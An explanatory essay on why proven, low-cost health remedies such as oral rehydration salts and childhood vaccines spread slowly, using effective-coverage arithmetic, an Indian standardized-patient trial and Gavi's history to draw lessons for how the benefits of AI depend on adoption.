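# Solutions That Existed but Were Not Adopted, and What They Imply for the Benefits of AI

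## What has to happen between an invention and its benefits

Economists call the spread of a new technology from its inventors to its potential users diffusion. It is often slow, and it can stop partway even for remedies that work, cost little and have been well known for decades. Some 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, and proven, low-cost measures plus decent health care could have prevented most of those deaths, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) release *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). The leading infectious diseases cause 54% of deaths under age five in sub-Saharan Africa and 9% in Europe and Northern America, a difference that WHO attributes to unequal access. According to Our World in Data (2026), fewer than one in five children with diarrhea in Chad and Cameroon get oral rehydration, a very effective treatment made of clean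 water, sugar and salts.

The gap between having a solution and using it also matters for artificial intelligence (AI). Technology executives are mostly optimistic about AI, and the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) suggests that it could give poorer countries a century's progress in a decade. Such benefits depend on use as much as invention. Software that reads chest scans doesn't help patients if their clinic never gets it or stops using it.

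### From a trial to everyday use

A new remedy has to go through several steps before it benefits anyone. Researchers first test it, ideally in a randomized trial, which assigns people, clinics or villages by chance to receive it or not, to show whether the remedy caused any difference in outcomes. A regulator then decides whether companies may sell it and for what purpose. A government, insurer, donor or user has to pay for it. Factories have to make it, warehouses and clinics have to stock it, and a health worker has to recognize the condition and offer the remedy. The patient then has to accept it and use it correctly, which for a drug means taking the right dose for the right number of days.

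Many remedies also depend on people continuing to use them. In 2025, 90% of the world's infants got a first dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, and 85% got all three, according to WHO and UNICEF estimates in allAfrica's *Global Childhood Immunization Coverage Inches Forward Despite Conflict and Hesitancy*. That drop is small because the series is short, whereas people have to choose to use a stove or clinic software every day.

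These steps often happen out of order with AI tools, because anyone with a phone can use a chatbot for a purpose researchers have not yet tested it for. The World Bank found that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

Trials mostly measure efficacy, which is how well a treatment or tool works when people use it as its makers intended. Effectiveness is how well it works in ordinary use, including lapses. The distinction comes from the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane, and Haynes (1999) explained in *Can it work?* why efficacy tends to be higher. Trials typically choose patients who have a careful diagnosis, no other serious illness and a good chance of following the treatment. They also use doctors who keep to a protocol and extra staff who look after the participants. Outside trials, patients typically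 take less than half of what doctors prescribe.

Haynes was commenting on an attempt at the harder kind of study, in which researchers tried to help general practitioners detect and treat depression among elderly people in residential care. The doctors' prescribing hardly improved, many patients refused to take part or dropped out, and the benefit was barely detectable even among those who stayed. Depression is treatable, but the program had trouble with nearly every step before and after treatment.

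The third basic term is coverage, the share of people in need of something who receive it. People who never visit a clinic still count as in need, and a visit counts as coverage only if the person gets the care they needed. Inequalities between rich and poor can arise both in who visits and in who then gets care, so *Socioeconomic inequalities in effective service coverage*, a comparison of 39 low- and middle-income countries, counts people who visit a health facility separately from people who get the care they needed there.

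### Why the losses multiply

These terms fit into a simple formula:

share of the possible benefit realized = coverage × correct use × efficacy

"Possible benefit" here means the benefit if everyone in need received a perfect remedy and used it perfectly. Coverage depends on licensing, financing, delivery and the user's decision. Correct use includes everything that happens afterwards, including whether people keep using the remedy. The last two factors together are roughly effectiveness.

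Karim and de Savigny (2023), in *Effective Coverage in Health Systems*, traced the idea to a 1978 paper by T. Tanahashi at the WHO that researchers barely cited for thirty years. In 1985 Peter Tugwell and colleagues in Canada independently developed a similar idea and put probabilities on it. Their chain had five links: coverage, accurate diagnosis, health workers' compliance with guidelines, patients' adherence, and efficacy. The three-factor version combines the middle three links into correct use.

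Suppose, with invented numbers, that a remedy reaches 60% of the people who need it, 70% of those people use it correctly, and it works for 90% of those who do. It then helps 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 37.8% of the people who need it, well below any of the three rates. The table shows the effect of some improvements.

| Change | Coverage | Correct use | Efficacy | Share realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.378 |
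| Perfect efficacy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| Wider coverage | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.567 |
| Some of both coverage and correct use | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.576 |

Inventing a flawless version of this remedy would add about four percentage points, while getting the old version to 90% of people would add about nineteen. Small losses also compound. If each of seven steps keeps 90% of the people who reach it, only about 48% (0.9^7) complete all seven.

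Karim and de Savigny found that published results often put the share of the benefit realized below 20% for interventions with efficacy above 80%. For malaria, Galactionova, Tediosi and colleagues (2015), in *Effective Coverage and Systems Effectiveness for Malaria Case Management*, cite an estimate that the standard combination drugs have 98% efficacy but are only about 38% effective in use. They estimate that the share of malaria fevers cured ranges from 8% to 72% across 43 African countries. Their data come mostly from surveys of mothers and other carers about young children's fevers, with assumptions replacing much of the missing data, and they warn against reading too much into any one country's number.

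The paper's worked example is Nigeria, where families sought care for about 84% of children's fevers but fewer than 32% of the fevers ended in a cure. Only about a tenth of the fevers for which families sought care were treated with the drug that national guidelines recommended. The model estimates that about 63% of fevers would have been cured if every provider had given the right drug. If every family had sought care and nothing else had changed, the paper puts cures at about 46%, though this looks too high because its own formula implies 32 divided by 0.84, or about 38%. By either estimate, a campaign urging parents to take feverish children to a provider would have added far fewer cures than ensuring that providers gave the right drug.

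In Nigeria, then, provider compliance came closest to being what economists call a binding constraint, the barrier that currently limits the result, so that easing any other changes little. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco developed the idea in *Growth Diagnostics* (2005) as advice for governments that want faster economic growth. Governments have limited political capital and cannot fix everything, so they should look for the constraint whose removal would directly raise growth the most, which may not be the largest distortion. A country with very high taxes on foreign borrowing can gain almost nothing from abolishing them if firms see nothing worth investing in.

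It is debatable how well this advice applies to health. Marcel Tanner, who drew the first staircase diagrams of these losses in 1990, pointed out that fixing one or two steps does little for the final result, and Galactionova and colleagues likewise favor modest improvements at several steps over a large improvement at one. The formula can support either approach, depending on the factors. If one factor is close to zero, improving the others does little until it rises. If several are middling, as in the invented example, there is no single bottleneck, and spreading the effort does about as well as concentrating it (0.576 against 0.567). The formula also leaves out cost. Raising coverage from 60% to 90% may mean reaching remote villages at many times the cost per person.

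Some of the formula's other simplifications make it too pessimistic. People who use a remedy badly may still benefit from it. *Cost-effectiveness of dihydroartemisinin-piperaquine compared with artemether-lumefantrine for treating uncomplicated malaria in children*, a comparison of the two drugs in Tanzania, assumed that treatment still worked for 10–30% of patients who did not follow the regimen. Using 20% in the invented example would raise the result from 0.378 to about 0.41. The formula also leaves out benefits to other people, which can be large, since curing one malaria patient removes a source of infection for the neighbors.

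Multiplying averages can also mislead, because each factor has to describe the people who made it through the step before. Suppose half a country has coverage of 0.9 and correct use of 0.9, while the other half has 0.3 and 0.5. The averages are again 0.6 and 0.7, but the share realized rises to 0.432, because most of the people with the remedy live where people use it well. Galactionova and colleagues expect differences within a country to pull the true figure below their estimates, but that seems to depend on whether good access and good care go together. Where they do, the true figure is higher than the estimate.

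### How long it takes, and how deep it goes

The formula covers a single point in time, but benefits also depend on when they arrive. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's first use anywhere and its first use in a given country. Intensity of use is how widely and how much people there use it after it arrives. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, estimates both for 31 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. It counts the lag from the year of invention instead of first use. The average lag was 41 years, with electricity averaging 49 and the internet 6.

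Intensity has not improved in the same way. On average, developing economies use a technology about 53% as intensively as advanced ones, and among technologies invented before 1990, the gap was wider for newer ones. Mobile networks are the exception, with 4G showing higher intensity in developing economies, but that series counts everyone living within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. The estimates also come from a fitted curve, and only 57% of the country-technology pairs gave results that were both plausible and precise.

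ChatGPT spread to many countries quickly, but the share of people using it varies widely between them. According to the World Bank, middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic within six months of its launch in November 2022, a very short lag by historical standards. In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted it, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries, where many people also have no internet access.

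Much of the difference in intensity comes from complements, the things a technology needs to be useful, such as electricity, trained staff or a referral hospital. Cars needed roads, gas stations and mechanics. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, which limits the benefits of any tutoring software, however good it is. For AI, complements include local data. A group affiliated with the University of Oxford built a model for sorting patients with suspected COVID-19 using records from British emergency departments, and its performance fell sharply on data from two hospitals in Viet Nam, where the patients were different. An AI tool's efficacy can therefore vary from place to place, and a forecast that applies the result of a London trial elsewhere may be wrong even if the tool is delivered well.

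### Three explanations for non-adoption

People may pass over something that works because they lack information. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches plotted the share of corn land that farmers in the American Midwest had planted with hybrid seed, and got S-shaped curves that rose slowly, then steeply, then leveled off. One possible explanation is that each adopter shows the neighbors that the seed works, so doubt shrinks as use grows. If lack of information is the main obstacle, telling people about a solution should speed up its adoption, and people who already know it works should already be using it.

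Or the users may be right to reject the solution. Trials measure the outcomes that researchers choose, while users also count the money, fuel, time and bother. The World Bank gives the example of a tractor designed for thousand-acre fields of a single crop, shipped to an African farmer who grows cassava, sorghum and millet on less than an acre. The mismatch is enough to explain why the tractor stands idle, without assuming that the farmer is ignorant. The sign of this is that people turn the solution down even when it is free and has been explained to them, or that they try it and give it up. If so, the "possible benefit" in the formula was too high from the start, and part of the apparent loss was not real.

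The last explanation is that institutions and incentives hold back adoption. Hausmann and colleagues describe distortions as gaps between an activity's value to the person doing it and its value to society. For example, a patient who finishes a course of malaria drugs protects the neighbors but gets nothing extra for it. Funders also have their own incentives. *malERA* (2017), a research agenda for eradicating malaria, suggests that malaria funding goes more readily to work on parasites, diagnostics, drugs and mosquitoes than to the health systems that have to deliver the results. A jump in use after a change in prices, rules or how providers are paid would support this explanation, provided the remedy and people's knowledge of it stayed the same.

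These barriers are harder to tell apart than to list. A mother who does not take her sick child to a clinic a day's walk away may not know what it offers, may rightly believe it is out of supplies, or may be unable to give up a day's pay. A household survey would record all three cases as a child who went without treatment.

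## Oral rehydration salts: a cheap treatment that providers know but often do not give

These explanations are easier to tell apart for oral rehydration salts (ORS) than for most remedies, because economists in India tested the suspected barriers by experiment. To give the treatment, a parent only has to stir the salts into clean water and get the child to drink it. A course of two packets costs about $0.15, according to Global Health NOW's *Child Diarrhea Has a Cheap and Easy Fix* (2024).

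### How sugar helps the body absorb salt and water

Diarrhea kills mostly through dehydration. In cholera and other severe infections, the intestine loses salt and water faster than the patient can replace them, which can be fatal within hours. Drinking salt water does little good, because the gut hardly absorbs salt when it is taken alone. During the European cholera epidemic of 1831, doctors learned to give the fluid through a vein instead, and this remained the standard treatment until the 1970s. But a drip requires sterile fluid, needles and trained staff, which were scarce in most of the countries where cholera was a serious problem.

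*Enteral Resuscitation*, a review of fluid treatment through the gut, explains why adding sugar works. The intestine secretes and absorbs fluid by separate mechanisms, so it can keep absorbing fluid during diarrhea. A protein in its lining carries sodium from the salt into the body together with glucose, a simple sugar, and water follows. This stops the dehydration even though the diarrhea continues.

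Physiologists discovered this joint transport in the 1950s, but the doctors who developed ORS in the 1960s did not know about it at first. Historians disagree about how much laboratory research contributed to ORS. *The History of Intravenous and Oral Rehydration and Maintenance Therapy of Cholera* credits observation of patients, while *Lessons from cholera & Vibrio cholerae* treats the discovery as a model partnership between physiology and clinical medicine.

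In 1968 David Nalin and Richard Cash, researchers in Dhaka, gave cholera patients a drink of glucose and salts in amounts that matched what they were losing, and the patients needed about 80% less intravenous fluid. Three years later cholera broke out among refugees from the war that created Bangladesh. The Indian pediatrician Dilip Mahalanabis was short of intravenous fluid, so he had staff hand out the drink in bulk. The death rate among the patients fell from about 30% to a few percent.

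That was an emergency without a control group, and the evidence on deaths still has a similar weakness. GiveWell's *Clinton Health Access Initiative — Oral Rehydration Solution and Zinc Distribution*, a grant report from a nonprofit that looks for cost-effective charities, relies on nonrandomized studies to estimate the effect on deaths. Its best guess is that ORS prevents 60% of deaths from diarrhea, with a likely range of 37% to 75%, and even 37% would be a large benefit for fifteen cents. UNICEF's *Market update* (2026) puts the reduction at up to 93% with full coverage of both ORS and zinc, a supplement that makes the illness shorter and milder.

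### Quick to arrive, slow to spread

WHO made ORS the center of its program against diarrheal disease in 1978, ten years after the Dhaka trial, and more than a hundred countries adopted it over the following decade. The adoption lag was short, but the intensity of use stayed low. Coverage in sub-Saharan Africa rose from 34% of children with diarrhea in 2012 to 40% in 2022, according to UNICEF's *Diarrhoea remains a leading killer of young children*. Household wealth explains little of the shortfall. Worldwide, 42% of children in the poorest fifth of households got ORS in 2022, compared with 48% in the richest fifth. Only 22% of children with diarrhea now get both ORS and zinc, and the target for 2030 is 70%.

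Andrus, Cohen and colleagues collected household surveys from 103 countries between 1996 and 2016 and found that ORS coverage rose by an average of 0.66 percentage points a year. At that rate a country with 40% coverage would need about 45 years to reach 70%. Coverage rose faster where governments worked better, where more women had regular checkups in pregnancy, where more parents sought care for a child with signs of pneumonia, and where families paid a smaller share of their health care costs. These are correlations, and most of the factors relate to the health system in general more than to ORS.

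Deaths have fallen much faster than coverage has risen. In the 1970s, WHO officials estimated that diarrhea killed at least five million children under five a year (Bollyky, 2022, *Oral Rehydration Salts, Cholera, and the Unfinished Urban Health Agenda*). UNICEF's estimate for 2024 is about 374,000. Estimation methods have changed a great deal, and WHO warns against comparing even successive rounds of the current estimates. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), which uses one method throughout, shows that the death rate from diarrhea at ages 1 to 59 months has fallen 75% since 2000.

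It is hard to establish how much of this decline is due to ORS. Sachar and Hirschhorn (2019), in *The frog skin that saved fifty million lives*, credit ORS with saving more than fifty million people. Fletcher (2026), in *Progress Reducing Early Childhood Mortality Has Slowed Sharply Since 2015*, attributes the decline since 2000 largely to safer drinking water and better awareness of early treatment. Since ORS coverage in Africa changed by only six percentage points in a decade, safer water and other prevention probably account for much of the recent decline.

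### Bangladesh and Egypt

Bangladesh got much further than most countries. The government began handing out packets through health facilities in 1981, but no company was making them commercially and rural areas ran short, according to *Bangladesh*, a history of the country's fight against childhood diarrhea. To get around the shortage, workers from BRAC, a Bangladeshi development organization, spent ten years from 1980 going from house to house, teaching mothers to mix a solution from water, salt and *gur*, an unrefined sugar that most kitchens had.

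BRAC paid these teachers according to how much the mothers remembered, which monitors checked by questioning mothers in a sample of the households some weeks later. This gave teachers a reason to make sure the mothers understood the lesson, whereas a flat fee for each visit would have rewarded hurrying through it.

The lessons made rehydration familiar across the country, but the home-made drink raised safety concerns because too much salt can harm a child. The emphasis then moved to factory-made packets, and by then mothers knew what they were for. A nonprofit called the Social Marketing Company sold the packets under the brand name ORSaline, and government clinics and community workers also gave them out.

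In Bangladesh, the habit of giving ORS spread well beyond doctors. *Understanding where parents take their sick children and why it matters*, an analysis of household surveys from several countries, reports that 77% of Bangladeshi children whose parents consulted shops or traditional practitioners received ORS, compared with 36% of Indian children who saw medically qualified providers. Better medical training therefore cannot explain the higher rate in Bangladesh.

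Egypt ran a national campaign in the 1980s that made ORS known to 96% of mothers and raised its use above 50%. After the campaign ended, use dropped to 34%. Each year there are new mothers who never saw the advertisements, so a campaign's effect starts to fade once it stops, even if nobody forgets anything. Other countries have seen similar reversals. In Swaziland, Andrus and colleagues found coverage of 85% in 2007, 57% in 2010 and 84% in 2014, and Ghana went from 46% in 2008 to 35% in 2011 and then 51% in 2014. Some of this may be noise in the surveys, but the swings are large. Bangladesh had a supplier that kept selling packets after the teaching ended, which Egypt seems to have lacked.

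### Actors with a sick child at home

By the 2010s, Indian parents and providers mostly knew about ORS too. *Pre-analysis plan for "What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea"*, by Wagner, Zutshi and colleagues, cites a 2016 national survey in which over 85% of women had heard of ORS. More than 60% of children with diarrhea saw a provider, but only 58% of those children got ORS. In an earlier study in Gujarat, every provider interviewed included ORS in their preferred treatment. Several programs that taught providers more about ORS had failed to raise its use. Researchers call this a know-do gap, the difference between what people know to be right and what they do.

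There were three main explanations for why providers often did not give ORS. They might believe that parents do not want it, since it tastes bad and is mostly sugar and salt. They might earn more from antibiotics, which bring in nearly twice the profit. Or they might have run out of packets. *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?* (Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues, 2024) tested all three at once among 2,282 private providers in 253 towns in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, and Karnataka, which is richer than average.

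The team trained 25 actors to play the father of a two-year-old with diarrhea. Each provider received one unannounced visit, and the symptoms always pointed to a viral infection, against which antibiotics are useless. For ethical reasons, the actors brought no child and said the child was at home. A computer assigned what the father would say at each visit. About a quarter of the fathers asked for ORS by showing the provider a photograph of a packet, a quarter asked for antibiotics in the same way, and a quarter asked the provider to recommend something. The rest also asked for a recommendation but said they would buy the medicine elsewhere, so the provider could not profit from the choice.

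To test the effect of stock, the researchers gave all providers in half of the towns a free six-week supply of ORS. They assigned whole towns because providers in the same town might have shared the packets. Because the study used actors, every provider saw essentially the same case. Real patients differ in how sick the child is and in which providers they choose, which would have made any comparison less reliable.

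| Suspected barrier | How the researchers varied it | Effect on ORS prescribing | Estimated share of under-prescribing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that patients do not want ORS | Father asks for ORS instead of leaving the choice to the provider | Up 27 points, from 28% to 55% | 42% |
| Empty stocks | Free ORS for all providers in half of the towns | Up 7 points on average, 17 at clinics that sell medicine | 6% |
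| Profit on other medicines | Father says he will buy elsewhere | None on average, up 9 points at pharmacies | 5% |

*Identifying barriers to life-saving diarrhea care* (2024), from the US National Institutes of Health, reports that 86% of the providers had said before the visits that they would give ORS to a child with diarrhea. When the father expressed no preference, 28% did, a know-do gap of 58 percentage points. Providers prescribed antibiotics in 70% of cases.

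Providers guessed that only 18% of their patients wanted ORS, but in household surveys about half of parents preferred it, more than chose any other treatment. Fathers who asked for antibiotics were about as likely to get ORS as fathers who asked for nothing, which suggests that providers assume parents who state no preference want something stronger.

### How much the 42% explains

Each share in the table depends on both how much a barrier matters where it exists and how common it is. A lack of packets can make a big difference at one clinic but explain little of the overall problem if most clinics have packets or write prescriptions for a pharmacy to fill.

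The published figures allow a rough check on the largest share, 42%. If providers think that 18% of patients want ORS, they think the other 82% do not. A request for ORS adds 27 points to the share of visits that end with it, so removing that belief for all of those patients would add about 0.82 × 27 = 22 points. When the father had no preference, 72% of visits ended without ORS, and 22 points is 31% of that shortfall. It would be 42% of a shortfall of about 53 points, which is close to the half of Indian cases that go without ORS in household surveys.

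This calculation assumes that providers come to see every patient as wanting ORS, though only about half of parents prefer it. If providers instead learned the true share, their estimate would rise from 18% to around 50%, and the same arithmetic gives a gain of about 9 points (0.32 × 27). Wagner and colleagues suggest either correcting providers' beliefs or encouraging parents to ask for ORS, and by this estimate the second looks considerably more promising.

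The experiment also did not change providers' beliefs directly. A father holding up a picture of a packet tells the provider what he wants, but he also makes a request that is awkward to refuse and shows that he knows the right treatment. A letter telling providers that many parents like ORS would convey only the preference, so it might achieve less than the trial implies.

Providers may be right that some parents want something stronger than ORS. *Treatment of diarrhea in young children* (Zwisler, Simpson and Moodley, 2013) reports that parents and other carers surveyed in India and Kenya in 2012 thought well of ORS. But when 404 Indian carers were asked which medicine for diarrhea was strongest, 62% put antibiotics first and 23% put ORS first. A parent can prefer ORS in an interview at home and still be disappointed when a doctor offers only sugar and salt.

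The three shares add up to 53%, which leaves 47% unexplained. Even among fathers who asked for ORS, 45% did not get it. Wagner told Global Health NOW that providers often see ORS as a supplement rather than a medicine, and that its benefit is hard to see because it prevents dehydration without relieving the symptoms. Some providers also prescribe only one product, usually an antibiotic, so that patients won't suspect them of padding the bill. These explanations are plausible, but the trial did not test them.

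The barriers also overlap, since some providers may lack ORS because they believe patients do not want it. *What Drives Poor Care for Child Diarrhea?* (2021), the trial's registry entry, cites a 2012 market study in Uttar Pradesh, another Indian state, in which only half of 300 private providers had ORS in stock and 38% never carried it. The most common reason for not stocking it was low demand from patients, at 35%, compared with 15% for low profit.

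The result may not hold elsewhere. In earlier experiments with actors in China, Currie and colleagues found that patients' preferences had little effect on the overuse of antibiotics. Financial incentives drove most of it, and doctors overprescribed only when they stood to gain. Household surveys in the two Indian states also gave rather different results from the actors' visits. In Bihar, 51% of children who went to private providers got ORS and 20% got antibiotics, and in Karnataka 67% got ORS and 13% got antibiotics. Some real parents may ask for ORS or add it themselves, and many probably don't know which of their pills are antibiotics.

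### Putting packets in homes before anyone is sick

If providers do not give ORS, one response is to deliver it directly to families. *The role of price and convenience in use of oral rehydration salts* (Wagner, Asiimwe and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in Uganda with 118 community health workers who served 10,384 households. Free home delivery before any child fell ill raised ORS use by 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 26), and children got treatment sooner. These figures come from *High impact funding opportunity*, a proposal to hand out ORS at vaccination visits, which treats them as only suggestive for its own plan because the delivery method is different.

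A much larger test is under way in Bauchi State, in northern Nigeria. The Clinton Health Access Initiative, a nonprofit that works with governments on health programs, is sending volunteers to give ORS and zinc to every household with a child under five. Some areas get the packets later so that researchers can compare them with the areas that get them first. GiveWell, which pays for the trial, estimated in 2023 that use would rise from 46% to 63% and that the program would prevent about 2,000 deaths at a cost of about $2.70 per child.

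Giving away a fifteen-cent product has been slow. Listing households and buying the packets delayed the campaign by roughly eight months, and the budget has grown from $6.6 million to $8.07 million, partly to follow families for a full year. Results were due in 2026, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Home-Based Distribution of Preventive Diarrhea Treatment Kits in Nigeria*. But Tundra Space's *The Impact of Pre-emptive Home Delivery of ORS + Zinc*, a copy of the trial's registry entry from May 2026, gives April 2027 as the completion date. A pilot in Chad is testing whether workers who already deliver malaria drugs to homes can also deliver ORS and zinc without doing their main job worse, according to GiveWell's *Clear Solutions — Evaluation of Oral Rehydration Solution and Zinc Distribution Pilot*.

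Two African countries have raised coverage by other means, but without a control group the cause is uncertain. In Sierra Leone about 85% of children with diarrhea get oral rehydration, and Our World in Data credits several policies, including free treatment for children. Zambia raised coverage with ORS and zinc from under 1% in 2012 to 38% in 2024. Berry (2025), in *More than half of under-5 deaths could be prevented*, attributes part of the gain to a pack that sells the two together. When its designers asked parents about problems with treatment at home, parents said that one-liter sachets were too big and that children disliked the taste. Berry co-founded the organization behind the pack and so is not a neutral source on its effect, but the parents' complaints are specific enough to be useful.

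### Which explanation fits

Providers in India don't know that parents would accept ORS, and parents don't mention it. Lack of knowledge about the treatment itself explains little of the failure to give it. Providers know that ORS works, most mothers have heard of it, and teaching providers more has not helped.

Families have some good reasons to refuse ORS. In one Ugandan survey, 62% of carers agreed that it tastes so bad that a child won't take it. It also doesn't visibly reduce the diarrhea, which is the symptom that worries them. Some children would recover without it, as Our World in Data points out, so a gap in coverage doesn't cause a proportional loss of life. But Ugandan families used much more ORS when it was free and already in the house, which suggests they had not rejected it. Still, if GiveWell's estimate for Bauchi is right, 37% of children with diarrhea would go without ORS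 even after volunteers had brought it to their homes, and some of their families may well be refusing it.

The explanation from institutions and incentives fits best, if incentives include keeping a customer happy. The 5% share for financial incentives covers only the profit on the medicine. A father who buys his drugs elsewhere can still take his child to another doctor next time, so the trial did not remove the provider's motive to please him. According to the pre-analysis plan, private providers worry more than public ones about satisfying patients, possibly to protect their market share. If so, the provider's guess about what parents want is partly a commercial judgment, and reminding providers of the correct treatment, as an AI adviser might, would not change that judgment.

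Wagner has suggested clinic posters that advise parents to ask for ORS. If half of parents did so and providers responded as they did to the actors, prescribing would rise by about 13 percentage points, for roughly the cost of printing the posters.

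## Vaccines: late delivery, missed children and refusal

Vaccination requires less of families than ORS does. A parent brings the child to a few appointments in the first year or two, and the protection lasts with no further effort at home. Governments do more of the work, because they have to choose a vaccine, pay for it, keep it cold and get it to a nurse on the right day. When a child goes without, the vaccine may not have reached the country yet, it may be in the country but out of the family's reach, or the parents or their leaders may have refused it. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, such as money to buy vaccines, nurses who visit remote villages, or a campaign to win trust.

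### From first licence to the poorest countries

*Implementing new health interventions in developing countries* (Brooks, Smith and colleagues, 2012) measured the time from a vaccine's first approval by a strict regulator to its first routine use in each country. Five years after approval, no low-income country had begun using any of the four vaccines studied. After ten years, 4% of them had, averaged across the vaccines. Rich countries were also slow, taking about 13 years on average to start giving hepatitis B vaccine, compared with 21 in low-income countries.

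The table tracks three of these vaccines. They protect against hepatitis B, a virus that attacks the liver, and two bacteria that cause meningitis and pneumonia, Hib (*Haemophilus influenzae* type b) and the pneumococcus.

| Vaccine | First licence | First low-income country | Half of the poorest countries | Half of the children there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B | 1982 | 1990 | about 2003 | by 2007 (forecast) |
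| Hib | 1987 | 1997 | 2008 | about 2009 |
| Pneumococcal | 2000 | 2009 | about 2014 | 2016 |

Some of these dates are approximate. *Charting the evolution of approaches employed by the Global Alliance for Vaccines* puts the first two licences a year earlier. The 2003 date for hepatitis B is the average starting year for low-income countries. The last date in that row is based on Gavi's 2002 forecast that coverage in the countries it funded would rise from 18% to 65% by 2007, and the true date may be later.

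For the other two vaccines, the last column is based on *Assessing vaccine introduction and uptake timelines in Gavi-supported countries* (Luthra, Zimmermann Jin and colleagues, 2021), which counts only children who complete the basic series against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP). About a fifth of children in these countries did not complete it, so half of those who did is only about 40% of all children. Gavi put pneumococcal vaccine coverage among all children at 49% in 2019, still just short of half.

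### What Gavi changed

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, is a partnership of governments, UN agencies, vaccine makers and the Gates Foundation that began in 2000. It pools donors' money to buy vaccines for the poorest countries, which pay a growing share as their incomes rise. Hepatitis B and Hib vaccines had been on the market for years when Gavi started, and regulators approved the first modern pneumococcal vaccine that same year. The table therefore allows a rough before-and-after comparison.

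The time it took for the first low-income country to get each vaccine hardly changed, at 8 years for hepatitis B, 10 for Hib and 9 for pneumococcal vaccine. But the spread from there to half of the poorest countries became much faster, taking about 13 years for hepatitis B, 11 for Hib and 5 for pneumococcal.

The long wait for the first introduction of a pneumococcal vaccine was largely due to the vaccine itself. The original version protected against seven strains, and there were doubts about how well these matched the strains that made children ill in poorer countries. Only Rwanda and The Gambia ever introduced it with Gavi's help, both in 2009. Versions covering ten and thirteen strains followed almost at once, and Luthra and colleagues found that these took about eight years from first licence to reach half of the children who complete the DTP series. Counted from the original version's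 licence, it took nearly seventeen years.

Rotavirus vaccine prevents a severe form of childhood diarrhea. According to Gosnell, Braid and Basnak (2023), in *Vaccine delivery*, its makers first tested the current versions mainly in Europe and the Americas, so in 2007 WHO recommended them only for regions with trial evidence. Trials in Africa and Asia then found lower efficacy. The vaccine prevented about half of severe cases in Malawi, compared with 85–95% in countries where few children die. But severe cases were so common in Malawi that it still prevented 3.9 of them for every 100 children vaccinated, compared with 2.5 in South Africa, where efficacy was about 75%. WHO recommended the vaccine worldwide in 2009. The three-year gap between the first national programs and that recommendation might have been avoidable if the makers had run the African and Asian trials alongside the others.

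In the 1990s, Hib vaccine cost more than twice as much per dose as the other vaccines in WHO's standard program, UNICEF had a single supplier, and The Gambia got the vaccine only because the manufacturer donated it. But uptake did not jump in 2000, when Gavi offered to pay, which suggests that price was not the main obstacle. Gavi's own history attributes the slow uptake to poor awareness of the disease, uncertainty about how much illness it caused, and lingering worries about cost. Hib pneumonia is hard to diagnose, so a country could have thousands of cases a year without its health ministry knowing.

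In 2005 Gavi put $37 million into the Hib Initiative, a campaign that collected evidence on the disease and helped countries make the case for the vaccine. WHO recommended the vaccine for every country the next year, and by 2009, 62 countries had introduced it with Gavi's support. This seems to fit the information explanation, except that officials lacked the information rather than parents.

Other things also changed in those years. Gavi was paying for a five-in-one shot that combined Hib and hepatitis B vaccines with DTP, so children needed no extra injections. Dutch scientists developed a way of making Hib vaccine that avoided the existing patents and passed it on to manufacturers in developing countries. The five-in-one shot had one supplier in 2005 and five in 2010, and its price has since dropped from about $3.60 a dose to between $0.78 and $1.29. Nobody can say how fast Hib vaccine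 would have spread with only the campaign or only the lower price.

Brooks and colleagues tried to separate such influences statistically across four vaccines and three malaria tools. When they adjusted for all the factors together, they found that countries began using a product at about twice the rate after an initial WHO recommendation. A large financing commitment had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. But the study covered only seven products, and recommendations and money often arrived within a year or two of each other, so this is weak evidence that financing didn't matter. The results fit the history of the Hib vaccine better than that of the pneumococcal vaccine.

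A Center for Global Development comparison is more favorable to Gavi. By 2017, 85% of the middle-income countries that qualified for its support had introduced pneumococcal vaccine, compared with 50% of those that had never qualified. The countries that qualified were poorer and probably had more deaths to prevent, so some of them would have introduced it first anyway. But poorer countries usually get new vaccines later, and these got one sooner. Average coverage across the vaccines Gavi supports reached 65% in lower-income countries in 2025, matching the rest of the world for the first time, according to Gavi's *Strong progress in lower-income countries underscores need for sustained investment in immunisation* (2026).

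The fastest case is the vaccine against group A meningitis, which was designed for the belt of 26 African countries where the disease used to cause most meningitis epidemics. Luthra and colleagues found that vaccination campaigns began about seven months after the vaccine was first licensed. WHO's advisers and Gavi's board had approved it before then, so their decisions did not delay the campaigns. Laboratories have not confirmed a case of group A meningitis in the belt since 2017, according to WHO.

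Even when a vaccine is approved and funded, countries may not introduce it right away. In Luthra and colleagues' data, 56% of countries waited at least a year to introduce a vaccine after Gavi had agreed to pay for it.

The delays clearly led to a very large number of deaths. Hib killed about 370,000 unvaccinated children under five a year, according to estimates from the 2000s. DTP coverage in Gavi-supported countries was 68% in 2000. If Hib vaccine had reached the same children and prevented nine in ten of these deaths (an assumption), it would have saved about 226,000 lives a year (370,000 × 0.68 × 0.9). Half of rich countries were using it by 1998 and half of poor ones by 2008. At 226,000 deaths a year, a ten-year delay would mean more than two million deaths. This estimate is crude, since some countries started earlier and others later.

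### Children who get nothing

A country can introduce every recommended vaccine and still miss many of its children. The usual measure is the number of "zero-dose" children, infants who did not get a first DTP shot in their first year. *The state of global immunisation in eight charts* (Geddes, 2026) reports WHO and UNICEF estimates of 13.5 million zero-dose children in 2025, down from 14.2 million in 2024 but still more than before the COVID-19 pandemic. About 6 million more children started the DTP series but did not finish it.

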